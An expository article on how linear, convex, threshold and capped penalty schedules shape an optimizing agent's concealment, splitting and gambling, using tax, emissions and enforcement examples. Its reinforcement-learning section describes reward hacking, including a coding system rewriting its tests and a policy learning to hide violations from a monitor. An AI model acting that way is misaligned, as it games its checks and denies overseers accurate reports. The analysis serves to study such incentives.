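# How the shape of a penalty schedule affects what an optimizing agent hides

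## Four shapes of penalty and four ways to respond

A penalty schedule is a rule that assigns a penalty to each size of violation. Tax codes, traffic laws, pollution rules and many of the reward functions used to train artificial agents contain such schedules. Two schedules can assign the same penalty to a given violation and still differ in shape. A penalty may grow in proportion to the violation, grow ever more steeply, jump at a threshold, or grow up to a cap. The shape matters because it can affect how an agent responds. The agent may obey, hide the violation, reduce it to just below a threshold, or commit a worse one when it can no longer escape the penalty.

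Economists have worked on the problem longest. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the subject to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, economists largely neglected it until Gary Becker took it up in 1968. Several hundred articles have followed.

### Violations, penalties and the chance of detection

Let x be the size of a violation, such as the income a taxpayer leaves off a return, the grams of carbon dioxide a car emits above a limit, or the number of days a tax return is late. The schedule P(x) gives the penalty for a violation of that size. Its slope, P′(x), is the marginal penalty, or the extra penalty per additional unit of violation. An agent deciding whether to break a rule weighs its gain against P(x). Once it has decided to break the rule, it chooses how far to go by comparing the gain from the next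 unit with P′(x).

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with a polluter. Each gallon of waste does $100 of harm to a lake, and the expected fine is $100 a gallon, so dumping five gallons instead of one raises the expected fine from $100 to $500. Under a flat fine of $100, the other four gallons would cost the polluter nothing. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for discouraging an offender from committing a worse offence by penalizing it more than a lesser one.

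If enforcers catch a violation with probability p, the expected penalty is p × P(x). A $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has an expected value of $100, and in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model a person commits the violation whenever the gain exceeds that amount. An authority that wants the expected fine to equal the harm h must therefore set the fine at h/p. But nobody can pay more than they own. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine for someone whose total wealth is $5,000 rises only until the harm reaches $500. For any greater harm it stays at $5,000, even if the statute sets no maximum.

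The basic model assumes that a person is indifferent between a sure loss of $100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. Many people would rather take the sure loss, so a rare large fine deters them more than its expected value suggests.

If the probability of detection, p, is the same for every violation, the expected penalty has the same shape as the schedule, only lower. Often p rises with the size of the violation, x, because large violations are easier to notice or because the police look harder for the people who commit them. The slope of the expected penalty is then p(x)P′(x) + p′(x)P(x), which can be positive even where the schedule is flat. For example, if the penalty is fixed at 20 and the probability of detection is x/100, a violation of 20 carries an expected penalty of 4, and a violation of 40 carries one of 8. Polinsky and Shavell apply the idea to kidnapping, where the police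 can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by putting more resources into hunting those who do.

### The four shapes

One formula for each shape is enough to compare them.

| Shape | Penalty P(x) | Marginal penalty | x = 8 | x = 20 | x = 28 | x = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 1 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Convex | x²/20 | x/10 | 3.2 | 20 | 39.2 | 80 |
| Threshold | 0 up to 10, 20 above it | 0, apart from the jump at 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
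| Capped | x up to 20, 20 thereafter | 1 up to 20, then 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All four formulas give a penalty of 20 for a violation of 20, so their differences elsewhere come from shape rather than overall severity. The convex penalty is mild for small violations and severe for large ones. Its marginal penalty is lower than the linear one until x reaches 10, and four times as high at x = 40. The threshold and capped penalties are identical from 20 upwards but differ below that. For a violation of 8, the capped penalty is 8 and the threshold penalty is zero.

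Carmakers in Europe face a linear penalty. When the average carbon dioxide emissions of a maker's new cars exceed its target, the European Union (2025) charges €95 per excess gram per kilometre for each newly registered car. For 2025 to 2027, it assesses compliance using three-year averages instead of annual ones.

That charge was convex from 2012 to 2018 under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The first excess gram cost €5 per car, the second €15, the third €25 and every further gram €95. A maker four grams over its target owed €140 per car, compared with €380 under the linear formula. The slope was constant after the third gram, so the schedule resembled a smooth curve such as x²/20 only near the target.

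Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, uses the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a charge on new cars with poor fuel economy, as an example of a penalty that jumps. For cars that get less than 22.4 miles per gallon, a drop in the rating from a decimal of .5 to .4, such as from 20.5 to 20.4, raises the tax by about $800 on average and by as much as $1,300. The tax jumps at several thresholds. Safety standards often have just one, and a firm is liable only if it falls short of it.

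The US Internal Revenue Service's *Failure to file penalty* is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month that a return is late, capped at 25%. Someone who owes $10,000 pays $500 a month for the first five months and nothing more after that. The same rule also contains a threshold. Once a return due in 2026 is more than 60 days late, the penalty is at least $525, or the whole of the unpaid tax if that is smaller. For someone who owes $1,000, the penalty is about $100 on the sixtieth day, then rises to $525 and stays there, because 25% of $1,000 is only $250. The penalty is therefore capped for the larger debtor but much closer to a threshold for the smaller one. Both debtors' total bills keep growing after the fifth month, because interest and a separate penalty for late payment continue.

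### Kinks and notches

Economists call a jump in the level of a tax or penalty a notch, and a jump in its slope a kink (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). The threshold penalty has a notch at 10. The capped penalty has a kink at 20, where its slope drops from 1 to 0. The old European premium had a kink at the target, where its slope rose from 0 to €5 a gram, and another after each of the first three grams.

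Suppose that each unit of violation brings a gain of 1 and that detection is certain. Under the threshold penalty, which has a notch at 10, an agent that stops at 10 keeps its gain of 10. At 11 it gains 11 but loses 20. It must reach 30 to be as well off as it was at 10, so it has no reason to choose anything in between. Researchers therefore look for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the lower-penalty side of a notch or kink, although theory and data disagree on how sharply people respond to jumps. A kink gives an agent a reason to stop only if the slope rises there. At the kink in the capped penalty, the slope falls, so the next unit of violation adds less to the penalty and the agent has an incentive to continue.

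Real notches are often more complicated than the formula. Slemrod distinguishes the pure notch, with the same slope on either side, from the zigzag notch, where the slope changes too. Israel's municipal property tax has a zigzag notch. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the annual rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. Since the higher rate applied to the whole floor area, passing 120 square metres raised the annual bill by a jump of 1,682.40 shekels, and each further metre was also taxed at the higher rate.

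Measurement errors can blur a notch. If an inspector may read a violation of 9 as 11, an agent at 9, below the threshold, already runs some risk of the full penalty. The expected penalty therefore climbs steeply around the threshold instead of jumping at it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who face such errors often have a motive to take more care than the standard requires, to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

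### Four responses

Lawmakers usually want the agent to respond by committing less. For example, a carmaker fits cleaner engines or a taxpayer files sooner, and x falls. The other responses lower the penalty or exploit its shape, and they leave most of the harm in place or add to it.

Concealment is effort that lowers the violation the enforcer sees, or the chance of detection, without lowering the violation itself. A firm that commits a violation of 28 but lets an inspector see only 20 pays P(20) instead of P(28). Hiding can require false bookkeeping, bribes or inconvenience, so the agent hides only as long as the expected penalty it avoids outweighs these burdens. Offenders can also hide their ability to pay, and Polinsky and Shavell mention hoarded cash, transfers to relatives and offshore accounts. They propose a separate fine for lying about one's wealth, equal to the original fine divided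 by the probability of an audit. If the original fine is $1,000 and audits catch one liar in four, the fine for lying would be $4,000.

An agent can also rearrange the violation so that it draws a smaller penalty. The simplest way is to stop just under a threshold. The agent can also split one large violation into several small ones. Slemrod repeats an anecdotal report that some buyers in Jerusalem take two adjacent flats of less than 120 square metres each and knock down the wall between them. A third way is to move into a category with a lower penalty. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon came onto the market. Rearrangement may be legal, and the European rules explicitly allow carmakers to pool their fleets, so that a maker above its target can offset its excess against a maker below.

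Finally, an agent that cannot avoid a penalty may gamble or go further. It gambles when it takes a risk that could shrink the violation or enlarge it, as when a firm already over a pollution limit tries an untested repair that may fix the leak or double it. It goes further when it deliberately enlarges the violation because doing so adds little or nothing to the penalty. For example, a kidnapper who already expects the maximum sentence has no legal reason to spare the victim.

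It can be hard to tell which response has occurred. A taxpayer whose reported income falls just below a threshold may have worked less, shifted income into another year, or lied about how much they earned.

### Which agents optimize, and how they learn the schedule

An optimizing agent here is anything whose behaviour moves towards whatever leaves it with the most after penalties and costs. If the agent gains G(x) from a violation of size x and lets the enforcer see only s of it, it tries to maximize G(x) − p × P(s) − C(x − s), where C is the cost of hiding the rest. Taxpayers, firms, offenders and computer programs that learn from rewards may all fit this description more or less well, but they differ mainly in how the schedule reaches them.

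People can read a penalty schedule, but they may mistake the average rate of a charge for its marginal rate, or never learn that a threshold exists. Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the probability and penalty people perceive, not on the true ones. Tax authorities, for example, keep some audit triggers secret. If people treated every chance of detection below 1% as though it were 1%, doubling the real chance from 0.5% would not increase deterrence. In a firm, the employee who breaks the rule may own far less than the fine, and the employer may have only limited means of controlling employees.

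In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns to repeat behaviour that earned reward and drop behaviour that did not. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sums this up as learning through interaction, feedback and refinement. The reward is a number the system receives for what it has done, and the policy is what it has learned to do in each situation. Developers also train language models, the systems behind chatbots, this way. The model writes an answer and a scorer rates it. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences, an AI judge, or an automatic check such as a set of tests for computer code.

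A monitor is a person, rule or model that checks behaviour for violations and triggers the penalty. Tax auditors and speed cameras are monitors. In RL the monitor is often a program, and the penalty is subtracted from the reward.

A penalty schedule affects an RL policy only through the rewards the policy receives in training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states that the reward function dictates the policy's behaviour. If no training attempt crosses a threshold, the jump in penalty at that threshold has no effect on the policy, however large it is. If the monitor misses a violation, the policy receives no penalty for it, and training reinforces whatever the policy did on that attempt, including anything that made the violation harder to detect. A policy can therefore learn to conceal violations without intending to deceive.

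Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how designers measure it, instead of doing the intended task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between the true objective, which training cannot measure, and the measurable proxy used as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the proxy but makes the true result worse. One of their examples is a coding system that rewrites the tests meant to check its program.

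A penalty for violations is also part of the proxy reward, because the monitor can penalize only the violations it detects. When a trained policy conceals violations, it is therefore exploiting the penalty, which is a form of reward hacking.

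## Theory: how much an agent hides under each shape

An agent's gain from understating a violation depends mainly on the slope of the penalty schedule, but its gain from making the whole violation harder to find, as a driver does with a radar detector, depends on the level of the penalty.

### Hiding part of the violation

Suppose an agent has already committed a violation of size x and is certain to be inspected. Let h now stand for the amount it hides. Hiding costs h²/20, and the agent pays the penalty only on the visible part, x − h. It therefore chooses h to minimize P(x − h) + h²/20.

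The marginal cost of hiding is h/10, so the first unit costs almost nothing to hide, the tenth about 1 and the twentieth about 2. On a smooth schedule, the agent keeps hiding until this marginal cost equals the marginal penalty, P′(x − h). Where the penalty jumps or stops rising, the agent also has to compare the total of penalty and hiding cost with and without hiding.

Under a linear schedule, the marginal penalty is 1 everywhere, so the agent stops hiding at h = 10. An agent with a violation of 8 hides all of it, because the marginal hiding cost is still only 0.8 at h = 8. An agent with a violation of 40 hides 10, which leaves a penalty of 30 and a hiding cost of 5. The total is 35, compared with 40 if it hid nothing.

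Under the **convex** schedule, the marginal penalty on the visible part is (x − h)/10. Setting this equal to the marginal hiding cost, h/10, gives h = x/2, so every agent hides half of its violation. For a violation of 40, the penalty is 20 and the hiding cost is 20. If the agent hid nothing, the penalty would be 80.

**Threshold.** Hiding avoids the penalty only if it brings the visible violation down to 10. An agent with a starting violation of x must therefore hide x − 10 units, which costs (x − 10)²/20 and avoids a penalty of 20. Hiding costs 5 for an agent that starts at 20 and 16.2 for one that starts at 28, so both hide. It would cost 45 for an agent that starts at 40, so that agent accepts the penalty instead. The cost of hiding equals the penalty at a starting violation of 30.

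**Capped.** Below the cap of 20, the agent behaves as it would under the linear penalty. Above it, hiding the first few units doesn't reduce the penalty. With a violation of 28, the best the agent could do by getting under the cap is to hide 10, for a total of 18 + 5 = 23, which is more than the penalty of 20 for hiding nothing. The agent no longer gains from hiding once the violation reaches 25.

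| Amount hidden | x = 8 | x = 20 | x = 28 | x = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Convex | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold | 0 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Capped | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the linear penalty, small violators hide everything and larger ones hide a fixed amount, so the share they hide falls as the violation grows. Under the convex penalty, the largest violators hide the most, but the smallest hide less than they would under the linear one. With a threshold, only agents moderately above it hide anything, and the agent at 28 hides more than it would under any other schedule. Under a cap, small violators still hide, but those well above the cap have no reason to. However, the cap also removes marginal deterrence above it, because a worse violation there draws no larger penalty.

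These amounts depend on the cost of hiding as well as on the penalty. If every unit cost 1.5 to hide, an agent facing the linear penalty would hide nothing. Under the convex penalty, it would hide everything beyond 15, where the marginal penalty passes 1.5. Steep parts of a schedule still encourage hiding, but the rule that everyone hides half comes from the cost formula.

Concealment can also make a tougher schedule look more successful than it is. If the authority doubles the linear penalty to 2x, an agent with a violation of 40 hides 20 units instead of 10. The inspector sees the violation fall from 30 to 20, although the actual violation is still 40.

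Being able to hide may even lead the agent to commit a larger violation. Suppose an agent gains 1 from each unit of violation and faces the convex penalty. If it cannot hide, it stops at 10, where the marginal penalty reaches 1. If it can, hiding half of any violation reduces its total loss from x²/20 to x²/40, so it continues to 20. The inspector sees a violation of 10 in both cases.

Some real schedules combine a jump with a steeper slope. Raskolnikov's *Six Degrees of Graduation* (2016) describes a US tax penalty of 20% for a "substantial" misstatement of an asset's value and 40% for a "gross" one. The higher rate applies to the whole underpayment, so a taxpayer just over the line has a motive to hide enough to get back under it, like an agent just above a threshold. A taxpayer further over the line saves twice as much by disguising each additional dollar as one below it does. Raskolnikov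 finds it easy to justify a penalty proportional to the tax underpaid, because the gain from cheating is proportional too, but knew of no analysis that justified a percentage rising with size.

### Hiding the whole violation

Now suppose the enforcer detects half of all violations and sees the full size of each one it detects. The agent can spend 4 to cut the chance of detection from 50% to 25%. Its expected bill is P(x)/2 if it does nothing and 4 + P(x)/4 if it hides, so hiding lowers the expected bill when the penalty exceeds 16.

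The next table shows P(x)/4, the most that each agent would give up to halve its chance of detection. An agent hides wherever this figure is above 4.

| Most worth paying to hide | x = 8 | x = 20 | x = 28 | x = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Convex | 0.8 | 5 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Threshold | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capped at 20 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capped at 15 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

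Under all four original schedules, the agent with a violation of 8 does not hide it, and the other three agents hide theirs. The flat stretches that stopped an agent at 40 from understating its violation do not stop it from hiding, because a penalty of 20 is worth escaping whether or not it would have risen further. If the cap is lowered to 15, no agent gains by hiding, whatever the size of its violation. If hiding cost 6 instead of 4, a cap of 20 would be low enough to prevent it, but the agents at 28 and 40 would still hide under the linear and convex penalties.

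The slope drops out because this kind of hiding changes the chance of incurring the penalty but not its size. A schedule that works well against one kind of hiding can therefore work badly against the other. Suppose a violation of 28 carries a penalty of 18 plus a tenth of the violation, or 20.8. Because the slope is only 0.1, an agent facing certain inspection would hide just one unit. If detection were uncertain, though, the agent would spend 4 to halve the risk of losing 20.8. If the penalty were instead half the violation, or 14, the slope of 0.5 would lead the agent to hide five units from a certain inspection, but the penalty would be too small for the agent to spend 4 on halving the risk.

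Which schedule is better therefore depends on how violations are discovered. A gentle slope helps most where inspectors reach everyone but rely on the figures they receive. A low penalty level helps most where violations stay unknown unless inspectors find them, but it also weakens deterrence. With a 50% chance of detection, a cap of 15 means an expected penalty of at most 7.5, and any agent that stands to gain more than that will commit the violation.

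### High fines and the cost of avoiding them

The classic argument for high penalties starts from the cost of catching people. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of the 1968 article that revived the subject), Becker considers offenders who respond only to the expected fine. Cutting the chance of detection from 50% to 5% and raising the fine from 20 to 200 leaves the expected fine at 10. The number of offences stays the same, but the state spends less on police and courts. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the state should combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine in this model equals the offender's entire wealth.

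Becker accepted that the argument fails for offenders who like risk, since a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the fine. Polinsky and Shavell add that it can fail for people who dislike risk, because the risk of a rare but ruinous fine harms them by more than the state collects.

The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that the highest possible fine may not be the best one if offenders can spend money on avoiding detection, because a higher fine encourages them to spend more. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, identifies three losses from this spending: the offender's money is wasted, enforcers must spend more to keep the same chance of detection, and offences that were not worth committing openly may become worthwhile.

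How far this undermines Becker's trade depends on how the hiding works. If a disguise halves the chance of detection, it is worth 5 to an offender who faces a 50% chance of a fine of 20, and 5 to one who faces a 5% chance of a fine of 200, so the trade leaves the motive to hide unchanged. If the disguise removes two percentage points whatever the starting chance, it is worth 0.4 to the first offender and 4 to the second. If the state raises the fine without cutting enforcement, both kinds of disguise become more valuable.

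Stanley's remedy is to make the penalty depend on whether the violation was hidden. In the example above, with a penalty of 20, an agent that hides expects to lose 4 + 5 = 9, against 10 if it does not. Suppose the authority keeps the penalty at 20 for hidden violations but lowers it to just under 18 for open ones. An open violation now costs slightly less than 9 in expectation, so the agent stops hiding. Its expected cost has barely changed, so the violation is hardly more attractive than before, and the agent no longer spends 4 on hiding it. Stanley proves that the authority can improve in this way on any set of penalties that leads offenders to hide. Raising the penalty for hidden violations above 24 would also stop this agent from hiding, but its expected cost would then be 10.

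The proof assumes that, on catching an offender, the authority can easily tell whether there was any concealment. A radar detector on the dashboard is easy to spot, but soft-soled shoes worn to keep a burglary quiet are harder to identify as concealment, and most people wear them for honest reasons. For devices that are hard to detect in use and have no honest purpose, such as forged identity documents, Stanley recommends banning or taxing the device itself. Some concealment is even useful. Containers that do not leak make someone who dumps toxic waste illegally harder to catch, but it is still better that they do not leak.

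A higher fine can also increase the number of offences. *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime* (Stanley, 1995) shows this with an example based on how Stanley's brother behaved. A driver has two chances to speed, one worth 40 and one worth 10. Speeding takes effort valued at 1 each time. Police catch every speeder who has no radar detector and 30% of those who have one. A detector costs 15.

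At a fine of 10, the driver does best without a detector, speeding only on the valuable trip, which yields 40 − 10 − 1 = 29. The other trip is not worth the fine. At a fine of 20, the same plan yields only 19. With a detector, the expected fine per trip is 6, so the two trips yield 33 and 3. That leaves 21 after paying for the detector, which is more than 19, so the driver buys it and speeds on both trips. The detector is a fixed cost, and once the driver has paid it, each trip carries an expected fine of 6, less than the 10 it carried under the lower fine.

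With these numbers, the driver speeds twice if the fine is below 9, once between 9 and 15, twice between 15 and 30, once between 30 and 80, and never above 80. The perverse effect is therefore confined to a middle range of fines. It also requires repeated opportunities to offend. Stanley proves that for a single offence, a higher fine always makes the offence less attractive, even when the offender's extra spending on concealment reduces the expected fine.

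Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, separate the level of a fine from its slope, meaning how steeply it rises with the seriousness of the crime. They model a group that repeatedly commits a crime together. The group chooses how serious the crime is and how much to spend on avoiding detection, and any member can inform the police in return for a lower penalty. Raising the fine by the same amount at every level of seriousness leads the group to commit a worse crime. The crime becomes milder if the slope increases while the fine for the current crime stays the same.

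The members' temptation to inform on the group explains the difference. A higher fine makes staying in the group less valuable, so the group must spend more on avoiding detection to keep everyone silent. Detection then becomes less likely, which lowers the expected marginal penalty. If the fine rises by 1 for each extra unit of crime, cutting the chance of detection from 50% to 25% lowers the expected fine for an extra unit from 0.5 to 0.25. The group is also less likely to lose its takings. Both changes encourage it to commit a more serious crime.

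This result is clearest when offenders who are caught forfeit their gains. If they keep their gains, a more serious crime also leaves each member with more after informing, and a higher fine worsens the crime under narrower conditions. Jensen and colleagues apply the model to price-fixing cartels, whose members have used private email accounts, unregistered phones and meetings abroad to avoid detection. For a cartel, the seriousness of the crime is the overcharge, the amount by which it raises its price. A higher fine can increase the overcharge only if there is a leniency programme, which reduces the fine for firms that report the cartel. Without one, a member can betray the others only by undercutting the agreed price, and a higher fine leads the cartel to charge less.

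### Equal penalties for violations that are unequally easy to find

An agent can also avoid detection by choosing a violation that is hard to find. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that many taxpayers do this. The chance of detection varies greatly between the items on a tax return, but the statutory penalties do not depend on it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest for the least conspicuous forms of cheating.

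The tax authority cannot set higher penalties for hard-to-find items by listing them in advance, because the same false deduction may stand out on one return and be hard to notice on another. Raskolnikov proposes an additional penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate amount on the same line of the return. This penalty is automatically higher where a false amount is harder to notice, because a larger legitimate amount makes a false one harder to spot.

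Two taxpayers each claim a false deduction of $5,000, one alongside $100,000 of genuine deductions and the other alongside $5,000. If the additional penalty were 10% of the genuine deductions, it would be $10,000 for the first taxpayer and $500 for the second. If auditors would catch the first 2% of the time and the second 40% of the time, the expected additional penalty would be $200 for both, so hiding the false claim among larger genuine ones would not lower the expected additional penalty.

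Real returns will rarely balance so exactly. The proposal works only to the extent that the legitimate amount predicts how hard detection is. It applies to deductions, credits and losses, so it does not cover cash income that a taxpayer never declares. Raskolnikov expects it to narrow the differences in expected penalties more for tax avoidance than for evasion.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

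An authority can offer a lower penalty to anyone who reports a violation before an investigation finds it, instead of raising the penalty for concealment. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) derive the condition under which offenders accept this offer. Let r be the reduced penalty, s the full penalty and p the chance of detection. An offender who cares only about the expected penalty reports if r is no greater than p × s. With a full penalty of 20 and a 50% chance of detection, the reduced penalty can be at most 10.

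The option to hide makes this condition stricter. If the offender can spend 4 to halve the chance of detection, the expected cost of staying silent falls to 9, as in the earlier example. The reduced penalty must then be no more than 9, a discount of 55% instead of 50%. Risk-averse offenders will accept a smaller discount, because reporting replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

A discount of the right size need not encourage violations. If r equals p × s, the offender's expected penalty is the same as before, so the same people commit the violation, but the authority saves on inspections. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the authority inspects 10% of firms. Without self-reporting, it carries out 100 inspections. If the 200 offenders report themselves, it needs to inspect only 80 of the other 800 firms to keep the same inspection rate. A larger discount lowers the expected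 penalty and weakens deterrence.

Where violations vary in size, an offender might confess to a small one to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell propose continuing to inspect people who admit to lesser violations. Suppose the reduced penalty is 5 for a small violation and 9 for a large one, and anyone caught lying pays 20 in total. A large violator who admits only to the small violation pays 5 and risks another 15. For this lie to cost at least as much on average as an honest report, the authority must inspect at least 4/15, or about 27%, of those who report a small violation. It must also inspect at least 9/20, or 45%, of those who report none. It need not inspect those who admit to the large violation, because they have nothing worse to hide.

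When violations are minor, processing reports may take more work than self-reporting saves. Self-reporting also saves little where enforcers watch everyone at once. If some speeding drivers confessed, for example, the roadside would still need as many police. Some offenders will not report because they underestimate the chance of detection, do not realize they have broken a rule, or know that their own violation is unusually hard to find. A discount based on the average chance of detection attracts the offenders most likely to be caught and leaves the best-hidden violations unreported.

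Kaplow and Shavell judged in 1994 that actual discounts were often too small. A US tax rule described by Raskolnikov illustrates the problem. For transactions with no real economic purpose beyond saving tax, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction on the return and 40% otherwise. If disclosure were certain to lead to a successful challenge, a taxpayer who saved $100 would pay $120 after disclosing the transaction, or $140 if caught without having disclosed it. Disclosure would therefore cost less on average only if the chance of detection exceeded 120/140, or about 86%. The threshold is above 50%, even though disclosure halves the penalty, because an undetected taxpayer also keeps the unpaid tax.

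## Theory: splitting a violation, gambling and going further

An agent that cannot easily hide a violation may still reduce its penalty by changing the violation itself. It can split the violation into smaller ones, or take a gamble that might remove it or make it worse. The agent can also go further if the next unit of violation adds little to the penalty. The table applies the four penalty formulas to each case.

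| Penalty for | Linear | Convex | Threshold | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two violations of 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A certain violation of 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 | 18 |
| An even chance of 0 or 36 | 18 | 32.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Going from 25 to 50 (extra penalty) | 25 | 93.75 | 0 | 0 |

### Splitting and merging

Splitting helps only if the enforcer penalizes each piece separately. Under the convex schedule, two violations of 10 then carry a penalty of 5 each, for a total of 10, which is half the penalty for a single violation of 20. Four violations of 5 would carry a total penalty of 5, and in general, splitting a violation into n equal pieces divides the total penalty by n. Under the threshold schedule, two violations of 10 carry no penalty, because neither passes the threshold.

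An agent can lower its total penalty by splitting a violation if the average penalty per unit, P(x)/x, rises with the size of the violation, and by merging violations if the average falls. Under the capped penalty, the average is 1 up to a violation of 20 and falls after that, so two separate violations of 20 incur a total penalty of 40, while a single violation of 40 incurs a penalty of 20. Under the linear penalty, the average is constant, so neither splitting nor merging changes the total.

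The risk of detection can discourage splitting. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, notes that if each offence carries a chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per offence, the chance over ten offences is 65%. The police also learn an offender's habits with each arrest, which raises p. An offender who would lose a job or a licence on any conviction therefore has a reason to commit a few large offences instead of many small ones, even if splitting would lower the fines.

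An enforcer can also add the pieces together and penalize the total. Jeremy Bentham proposed something similar in *The Rationale of Punishment* for habitual frauds such as issuing false coin. He argued that the punishment should outweigh the profit from all the offences the culprit has probably committed, not only the one discovered. Adding up violations removes the gain from splitting under a convex or threshold penalty. It can backfire under a capped penalty, because treating two violations of 20 as one violation of 40 halves the total penalty if a violation of 20 already reaches the cap.

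### Gambling

Suppose an agent has a violation of 18 and can try a repair that is equally likely to remove it or to double it. The average violation is 18 whether or not the agent tries. Under the capped penalty, failure raises the penalty from 18 to 20 and success removes it, so trying the repair lowers the expected penalty from 18 to 10. Under the threshold penalty, the penalty is already 20 and stays at 20 if the repair fails, so the agent can only gain by trying. Under the convex penalty, trying the repair doubles the expected penalty from 16.2 to 32.4, so the agent would accept up to 16.2 in extra penalty to avoid the gamble.

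A gamble that leaves the average violation unchanged raises the expected penalty where the slope of the schedule rises, lowers it where the slope falls, and has no effect where the schedule is a straight line. Under a threshold penalty, a gamble can raise or lower the expected penalty, depending on where the agent starts. An agent with a violation of 8 incurs no penalty, and an even chance of 0 or 16 would give it an expected penalty of 10, so it avoids the gamble. Only agents that have already crossed the threshold have reason to gamble this way.

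A cap can also make a bad gamble attractive. If the failed repair raised the violation to 100 instead of 36, the expected penalty under the capped schedule would still be 10, although the average violation would rise from 18 to 50.

Limited wealth caps every rising penalty. An agent that owns 45 can pay the convex penalty in full only for violations of up to 30, and a violation of exactly 30 would take everything it owns. If it gambles instead on an even chance of a violation of 0 or 60, its expected loss halves to 22.5, because it cannot pay more for 60 than for 30. A convex penalty therefore discourages gambling only among agents that could still pay a larger penalty.

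### The best contract for an agent that can gamble

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies the same problem from the side of pay. An employer (the principal) pays an agent according to output. The agent chooses how hard to work and then privately learns how much output that work will yield. Before the employer sees the result, the agent can add, at no cost, any gamble that leaves average output unchanged. A fund manager who is behind in the autumn does something similar by moving into riskier shares.

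The **concave closure** of the agent's payoff gives the most it can expect from a gamble with a given average output. It is the lowest curve that lies nowhere below the payoff and whose slope never increases. On a graph of payoff against output, it looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of the payoff curve, running straight between two points of contact wherever the curve dips. Its height at output x is the largest value of (1 − p)v(w) + p·v(z), where v is the payoff and the gamble yields w with probability 1 − p and z with probability p, averaging x. Where the payoff lies below the closure, the agent can gamble between the two points of contact and expect a payoff equal to the closure's height.

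Suppose a contract pays a bonus of 20 for an output of 40, the most the agent can produce, and nothing for less. An agent with an output of 30 would get nothing without gambling, but it can take a gamble with a 75% chance of raising output to 40 and a 25% chance of reducing it to 0, for an expected payoff of 15. If the employer had instead paid 15 for an output of 30, the agent would have had the same reason to work and the employer would have paid the same on average, but the agent would not have risked an output of zero.

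Barron and colleagues prove that this replacement works for any starting contract, leaving the agent nothing to gain from gambling and the employer at least as well off. If either side dislikes risk, the employer does strictly better.

For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability (it can be charged only up to a fixed amount), the best contract is a straight line. If gambling were impossible, the employer would pay only for very high outputs, because they are the strongest evidence of hard work. That contract has a rising slope, so an agent that can gamble will exploit it. A contract with a falling slope prevents gambling but gives less reward for the high outputs that hard work makes more likely. The straight line is the closest the employer can get to its preferred contract without encouraging gambling.

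The result depends on those assumptions. If gambling directly reduces the agent's payoff, the best contract bends upward somewhat, and it approaches a straight line as that reduction shrinks. If the agent dislikes risk, the contract need only ensure that the agent's satisfaction never rises at an increasing rate as output grows.

For penalties, the shape that discourages gambling is reversed, because the agent's payoff falls as the penalty rises. A penalty that rises ever more steeply with harm discourages gambling, just as pay that rises ever more slowly with output does. Gambling can lower an agent's expected penalty as far as the highest curve that is nowhere above the schedule and whose slope never falls. If violations can range from 0 to 40, an agent at 18 can reduce its expected penalty to 9 under the cap by gambling between 0 and 40, and to 5.3 under the threshold penalty by gambling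 between 10 and 40. If violations could reach 400, the agent could reduce its expected penalty under the cap to only 0.9, with the average violation still at 18.

A linear penalty prevents gambling only if it stays linear up to the worst possible violation. An agent that owns 25 cannot pay more than that, so if it could commit a violation of 50, the slope can be at most 0.5. That slope removes the motive to gamble but will not deter an agent that gains 0.6 from each unit of violation. An authority facing poor agents may therefore have to choose between deterring violations and discouraging gambles.

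### Targets, floors and caps in managers' pay

In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen applies similar reasoning to company bonuses. In a typical scheme, a manager receives only a salary until performance reaches about 80% of the budget target. At that hurdle the bonus jumps from zero, then rises with performance up to a cap at about 120% of the target.

Managers who might just miss a bonus hurdle pull revenue forward and postpone expenses. Managers at one heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse near the customer to book the sales in time. They earned their bonuses, but the extra cost lowered the company's profit.

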